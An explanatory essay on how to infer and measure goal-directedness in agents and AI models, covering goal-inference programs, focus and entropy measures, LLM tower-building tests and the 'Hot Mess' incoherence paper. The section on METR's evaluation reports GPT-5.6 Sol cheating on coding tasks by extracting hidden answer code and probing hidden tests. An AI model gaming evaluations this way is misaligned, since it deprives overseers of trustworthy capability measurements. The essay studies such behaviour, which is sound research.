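The robot's history is also useful evidence. The robot is probably broken or lost if it came from a vacuum cleaner factory, but probably working well if it came from a laboratory that crash-tests cars. Using this evidence also means assuming that an agent's goal is whatever its makers intended, or whatever the process that produced it selected for. That is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, although an engineer may build something other than what she intended. It is less reasonable for people. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the idea that some human biases were sensible in our ancestors' environments, but object that human goals certainly aren't the same as evolution's.

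We can also change the incentives. Suppose the teacher offers a large prize for full marks on the true/false test. The reverser might now get 20 out of 20, while the candidate who thinks that "true" is the mark for a false statement would still get 0. The prize could therefore distinguish two candidates whose earlier answers were identical, but only if we assume that both want it and know how to try for it. Someone who took the anti-rational reading seriously could say that the reverser hates money and is bad at avoiding it. Almost nobody would believe this, but we reject it because of what we already think about people and money.

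### Finding the goal of a failed plan

People can often tell what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. Infants of 18 months seem to do this, since they offer help to adults whose plans have gone wrong. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a program that does something similar, described in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Many earlier programs were built on the assumption that an agent knows the best route to its goal and sometimes slips, or that it can always reach the goal eventually. Neither kind works well when an agent makes a bad plan and gets stuck.

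The program starts with a list of possible goals. For each goal, it simulates agents that examine a limited number of positions, carry out whatever partial plan they have found, and then plan again. The limit varies at random, and the search usually follows the most promising positions. As the real agent moves, the program raises the probability of a goal if simulated agents with that goal tend to move the same way.

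In one test, an agent moves through a maze that contains a red, a yellow and a blue gem. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent picks up a key and uses it on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. A program that infers the agent's goal from its actions cannot distinguish between the three gems when the agent picks up the key. It rules out red when the agent walks past the door to the red gem, and identifies blue as the goal when the agent opens the wrong door. The mistake is the best evidence of the goal, because there is little reason to open that door except to get closer to the blue gem.

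Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also showed ten such paths, six of them inefficient or failed, to eight people and asked them every six steps what the agent wanted. The program's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average answers, compared with 0.51 for an older method that assumes random slips. In one case the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, but the older method still rated the yellow gem as the likelier goal because it treated the change of direction as noise. Eight people are too few to show much about human judgement in general, but the gap between the methods is large.

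In a larger test with the same kind of maze, the program's first choice was right 74% of the time after a quarter of the path, compared with 33% for guessing. The older method was right 44% of the time at that point but reached 80% after three quarters, while the program stayed at 74%. The older method had an advantage because the researchers gave it the full set of paths in advance. When five people controlled the agent, the program was right 79% of the time after three quarters of the path.

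These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the program has built-in normative assumptions that the agent wants one of the gems on the list and makes an honest but limited effort to plan how to reach it. An agent that wanted to get stuck could use up its key on the same door, and the program would infer that it wanted the blue gem. We could add "get stuck" to the list of goals, but the answer would then depend on how likely we thought that goal was before observing the agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people can have infinitely many goals, while their program considers only a few.

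### When the scorer has to choose the goal

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a practical version of this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It wanted to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

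The model often cheated, which in METR's definition means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate of the time horizon depends on how the scorer counts these runs:

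| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. A run that steals the answer has failed if the goal is to solve each task within its rules, but has succeeded if the goal is to get the highest score by any means. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how often the model does the work properly. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer.

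But a cheating run is poor evidence of what the model could do if it tried to solve the task properly. The model may have cheated because it couldn't find a solution, or because cheating was easier. Counting the run as a failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved the task, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. When METR left out such runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

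METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the general trend. It also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have changed the estimates for the same model.

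## Can trying be measured apart from succeeding?

In a long match, DeepMind's go-playing program AlphaGo would lose consistently to AlphaZero, a stronger program from the same company. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, thinks we should still say that AlphaGo aims to win, because a bad go player usually loses but doesn't seem any less intent on winning than a good one. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards AlphaGo can predict that it will look for winning moves without predicting that it will win.

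Shimi accepts that competence still matters a little. If someone plays badly enough, it becomes debatable whether they are trying to win at all. He therefore proposes to measure *focus*, or how far a system is trying to reach a particular goal, in four steps:

1. Describe the goal as a set of states, such as all the final positions in which AlphaGo has won. Give a reward of 1 for these states and 0 for all others.
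2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with this reward. Include policies from the middle of training, so that weak players count too.
3. Measure how far the agent's policy is from the nearest policy in the collection. If neither policy involves chance, this can be the number of situations in which they choose different actions.
4. Give the agent a higher focus the smaller this distance is.

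AlphaGo learned partly from rewards for winning, so its policy should be close to the collection whether or not it beats AlphaZero.

The difficulty is deciding which policies belong in the collection. If training can be as short as we like, every policy belongs, because we could start with that policy and stop at once. Shimi suggests requiring enough training for the learner to update its estimate of every action in every situation at least once. A reader objected that a Go program that had visited every position would already be extremely capable.

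On the teacher's true/false test, this requirement would turn focus back into an ordinary score. A learner who has tried both answers to every question and seen the marks knows every correct answer, so the collection would contain only the expert's answers. Each wrong answer would move a candidate one step further from the expert, so a typical coin-flipper would be half the maximum distance away and the reverser the full distance.

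Other readers found two more problems. The first is that a learning method could include an odd rule, such as "if the goal is to win at go, produce this policy, and otherwise learn normally". If we allow every possible method, any policy could result from training on any goal, much as a planner that ignores rewards can fit any goal to any behaviour. We could avoid this by allowing only a few standard methods, but the second problem is that the simplest of these learn about each situation separately, so nothing they learn in one position helps them in another.

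Agents with different goals can also have nearly identical policies. Suppose an agent in a row of 1,000 rooms can either go on to the next room or return to the first. One agent gets a reward in room 500 and another in room 501. Both agents' policies are to go forward from every room before 500 and return to the first room from 501 onwards. They differ only in room 500, so each agent has almost the highest possible focus on the other's goal, even though the agent that wants room 500 never reaches room 501. Shimi replied that we may not be able to distinguish two such goals from behaviour.

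Shimi noticed that trivial goals get the highest focus. If a goal includes every possible state, no policy can miss it, so every policy is fully focused on it. A reader gave a less extreme example: an agent that only wants to fetch bananas is also fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". Shimi would weight each goal in inverse proportion to the number of states it includes. The reader suggested testing the agent in many environments and using its lowest focus. If one environment had no bananas but had a chessboard on which the agent could checkmate in one move, an agent that ignored the board would have a low focus on the combined goal.

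### Results that are unlikely to be accidents

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, don't need a collection of trained policies. They ask how well a goal predicts what an agent does. For every average result that an agent could achieve on the goal, they find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies range from one that makes the best choices, through uniform guessing, to one that makes the worst. They then see which of them best predicts the agent's actions. For each decision,

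score = average log₂(probability that this policy gives to the agent's action) − log₂(1 / number of possible actions)

For several decisions, we add their scores. The last term is how well uniform guessing predicts the agent, so the total is the improvement over guessing. In the cases below, the policy that predicts best is the most random one with the same average result as the agent. *Entropy* is the usual measure of randomness, so the result is called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*.

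Suppose an agent has to choose between a right and a wrong action, and chooses the right one with probability p. The most random policy with the same average result also chooses it with probability p, so the score in bits is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| How often the agent is right | Score in bits | Score with a minus sign for worse than random |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
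| 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| Never | 1 | −1 |

An agent that is never right scores 1 bit, the same as one that is always right, because knowing the goal lets us predict both perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits a measure of how unlikely an agent's result is to be an accident. They add that one could argue for a negative score when an agent does worse than random, as in the last column, but they omit the minus sign for simplicity.

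On the teacher's test, with ten true and ten false statements, the expert and the reverser both score 20 bits for the goal of getting points. The coin-flipper and the candidate who always writes "true" score 0. A rock that can do only one thing also scores 0, because there is nothing to predict. This improves on Xu and Rivera's measure, which gave the expert, the reverser and the candidate who always writes "true" the same value on this test.

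This measure is incomplete. If fourteen of the statements were true, a candidate who always wrote "true" would score 2.4 bits while ignoring the questions. The sign of the score also depends on which goal we name, because the reverser scores −20 if the goal is to get points and 20 if the goal is to avoid them.

The measure doesn't handle Shimi's example well either. Suppose the goal is to beat AlphaZero, and AlphaGo loses every game. A player who picks legal moves at random would too. The most random policy with AlphaGo's results is therefore random play, so AlphaGo scores 0 however carefully it chooses its moves. It would score highly against an opponent that it could beat but a random player couldn't. AlphaGo would also do much better than a random player at a less demanding goal, such as losing by as few points as possible.

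A similar effect seems to appear in the paper's experiments. An agent crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares towards a goal in the top right corner, while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff along the top row. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is 0.69 on their scale. An agent that always made the best move scored 37.8. One that moved at random 10% of the time and otherwise made the best move scored 2.4, and at 50% random moves the score was 0.2. The drop is probably so large because random steps near the cliff lower the average result so much that a much more random policy can match it.

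When a program searched for the goal that best explained the moves, the agent with 10% random moves scored 26.1. Its behaviour was still very regular, but the official reward predicted it poorly.

Another experiment extended the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction along the edges. The score of the best policy for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying, because more policies reach it. But the scores from the search for the best explanation stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the official one.

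If the search included goals that refer to the agent's own actions, any policy without randomness would get the maximum score. To avoid the trivialisation objection, MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider only goals about other things, such as where the agent ends up. They warn that the score may then be low because the tester didn't think of the right goal, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent has no goal.

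### Comparing agents with their own ability

An agent can fail because it is bad at searching for a solution or because it stops searching too soon. One of the researchers behind the program that inferred goals in the gem maze made this distinction in the discussion of *Focus*. To apply it, we need to know how well the agent could do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate this from how well a language model does each part of a task separately. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use the available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

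goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

This measure resembles the normalised score used for Atari games, but the reference is the model's own estimated ability instead of a human's, so a weak model can score 1 by doing its best. A model that does worse than random gets a negative score, called "anti-goal-directedness". A score above 1 would mean that the model's ability had been underestimated.

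In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can using two blocks from a set of three, four or five, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so it needs several to get a good estimate.

Everitt and colleagues test how well the model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only has to report the height of one block. They then simulate the tower task by adding randomly chosen errors from the measuring task to the blocks' real heights, picking the two blocks that seem tallest, and calculating how tall the tower would really be. The average over 10,000 simulations is the result they expect if the model uses its full ability.

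Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Two random blocks have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. If the model could average 17 cm given its measuring errors, but its towers average only 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6. The half centimetre between 17 and 17.5 doesn't lower the score, because it comes from the model's limited ability.

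The other tasks work the same way. In one, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to plan two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also has to build them, while 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. A final task combines measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each number of blocks.

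Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but still seemed to fall slightly short in the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and the longer text in the larger tasks didn't explain the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

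Goal-directedness differs from ordinary performance, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o show. They built towers to a given plan almost perfectly, but when they also had to make the plan, they did no better than the other models. They therefore scored lower on goal-directedness than models that built less well but lost less of their ability in the larger task.

The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a property of the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability would have allowed.

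A low score may have other causes. Combining several abilities may itself be an ability, and a model that lacks it could do its best and still fall short. Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always had the right general plan, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case the models were balancing the quality of the tower against the length of the reply. The results may also not apply to current models. The tests took place in March and April 2025, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering because these often invented the environment's responses.

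The method also relies on the agent making a proper effort at the separate parts. Suppose the teacher asks the reverser each question in conversation before giving him the written test. If he answers honestly in conversation and then reverses his written answers, his goal-directedness is (0 − 10) / (20 − 10) = −1. If he gives wrong answers in conversation too, and the teacher takes 0 as the best he can do, it is (0 − 10) / (0 − 10) = 1, the same as for someone trying as hard as he can to get points.

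The score of −1 doesn't prove that he wanted to fail. The candidate who thought "true" was the mark for a false statement would also get −1, since she would answer correctly in conversation and get everything wrong on paper. The comparison shows that each had an ability the written score didn't reflect, but it doesn't show why.

### Failing in the same way or a different way each time

The reverser makes the same mistakes every time he takes the test, while the coin-flipper makes different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study whether capable AI models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

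The idea comes from a small survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and organisations. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and had to consider capability while ignoring how effectively it was used. Six more ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each one's behaviour fitted a single, consistent set of goals. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

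This is weak evidence, because only eleven people made the rankings and they were judging by impression. Someone may also call an animal or a company incoherent when its plans are just too complicated to follow. Hägele and colleagues therefore looked for something they could measure directly. They gave models the same task many times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

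*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. The model's *error-incoherence* is its variance divided by its error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

If the model passes a pass-or-fail question with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

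| How often the model passes | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single question of this kind, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 90% of the time counts as far more incoherent than one that passes 10% of the time. Over many questions, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are distributed. A model that always passes 90 questions and always fails the other 10 also has a 90% pass rate, but its error-incoherence is 0.

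Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, asking each question at least 30 times. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems with automatic tests, and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options almost every time on one safety question, which they chose because its answers varied so much.

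Their most robust finding is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more incoherent.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance, so the larger models got closer to the right target but still reached it unreliably.

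Averaging several answers made the models more consistent. With o4-mini, an average of 32 answers had about one thirty-second of the variance of a single answer, but the same bias. Averaging is harder when a model takes actions it can't undo.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained into the system. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal people trained into them.

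RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical meaning of "incoherence" is very different from the everyday one, and that the experiments don't justify conclusions about future AI. The table supports his first point, since few people would call a model that is right 90% of the time incoherent. It also suggests that improvement could explain some of the results on hard questions. If a larger model goes from never answering a question correctly to being right half the time, its errors become more incoherent. The current version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the clearer term "error-incoherence", where the conference abstract says "incoherence".

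Error-incoherence is a share of a model's errors, so a model can complete much longer tasks than its predecessor and fail less often, yet be less consistent in how it fails. Models could therefore be getting less coherent while the industry competes to have them work on longer and longer tasks, which one reader of RobertM's essay found absurd.

According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the experiments don't settle what the results mean. It objects to the main experiment, which groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Comparing attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, but a model may reason for longer on one attempt because it is already unsure. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly less incoherent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So the longer reasoning may result from whatever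 makes the errors incoherent, rather than causing the incoherence.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts that paper's main finding but argues that its measure of incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, a developer couldn't work out what to fix from that measure alone, even if it were sound.

### Why a consistent mistake need not mean a different goal

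Hägele and colleagues describe failures that come mostly from bias as systematic misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But bias has many other causes. The reverser, the candidate who misread the instructions and the one who always writes "true" would all have an error-incoherence of 0 if they took the teacher's test many times, because each would give the same wrong answers every time. A person who believes the world is getting worse could also get the same quiz questions wrong every time. Of these four, only the reverser wants a low score.

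Inconsistent mistakes don't show that an agent has no goal, either. Suppose each question on the test has four options, and a candidate who knows every answer picks one of the three wrong options at random each time. He reliably scores 0, as he intends, but his answers keep changing. By one version of the paper's measure, his error-incoherence is 1/3, and that of someone who guesses among all four options is 1/2. If he chose the same wrong options every time, his error-incoherence would be 0, though his goal and score would be the same.

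The paper also divides bias into two parts. One is the gap between what a model does on average and what its developers trained it to do, and the other is the gap between that training objective and what they wanted. This division bears more directly on goals, but the experiments don't measure the two parts separately. The researchers think the training objective fitted their tasks well, in which case most of the bias would be the gap between the objective and the model's behaviour. But a false belief or a missing skill could cause that gap as easily as a different goal could.

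A record of errors is not enough to tell these causes apart. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal. The researchers therefore began with ordinary tests of what their agent could do. They then changed its environment in controlled ways and checked whether they could read information about the goal from the model's internal activity.

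Their agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected its behaviour. If such a cue were in the same place on every trial, an agent might make the same wrong turn every time while still trying to reach the real goal. Moving or removing the cue would be a simple way to test for this.
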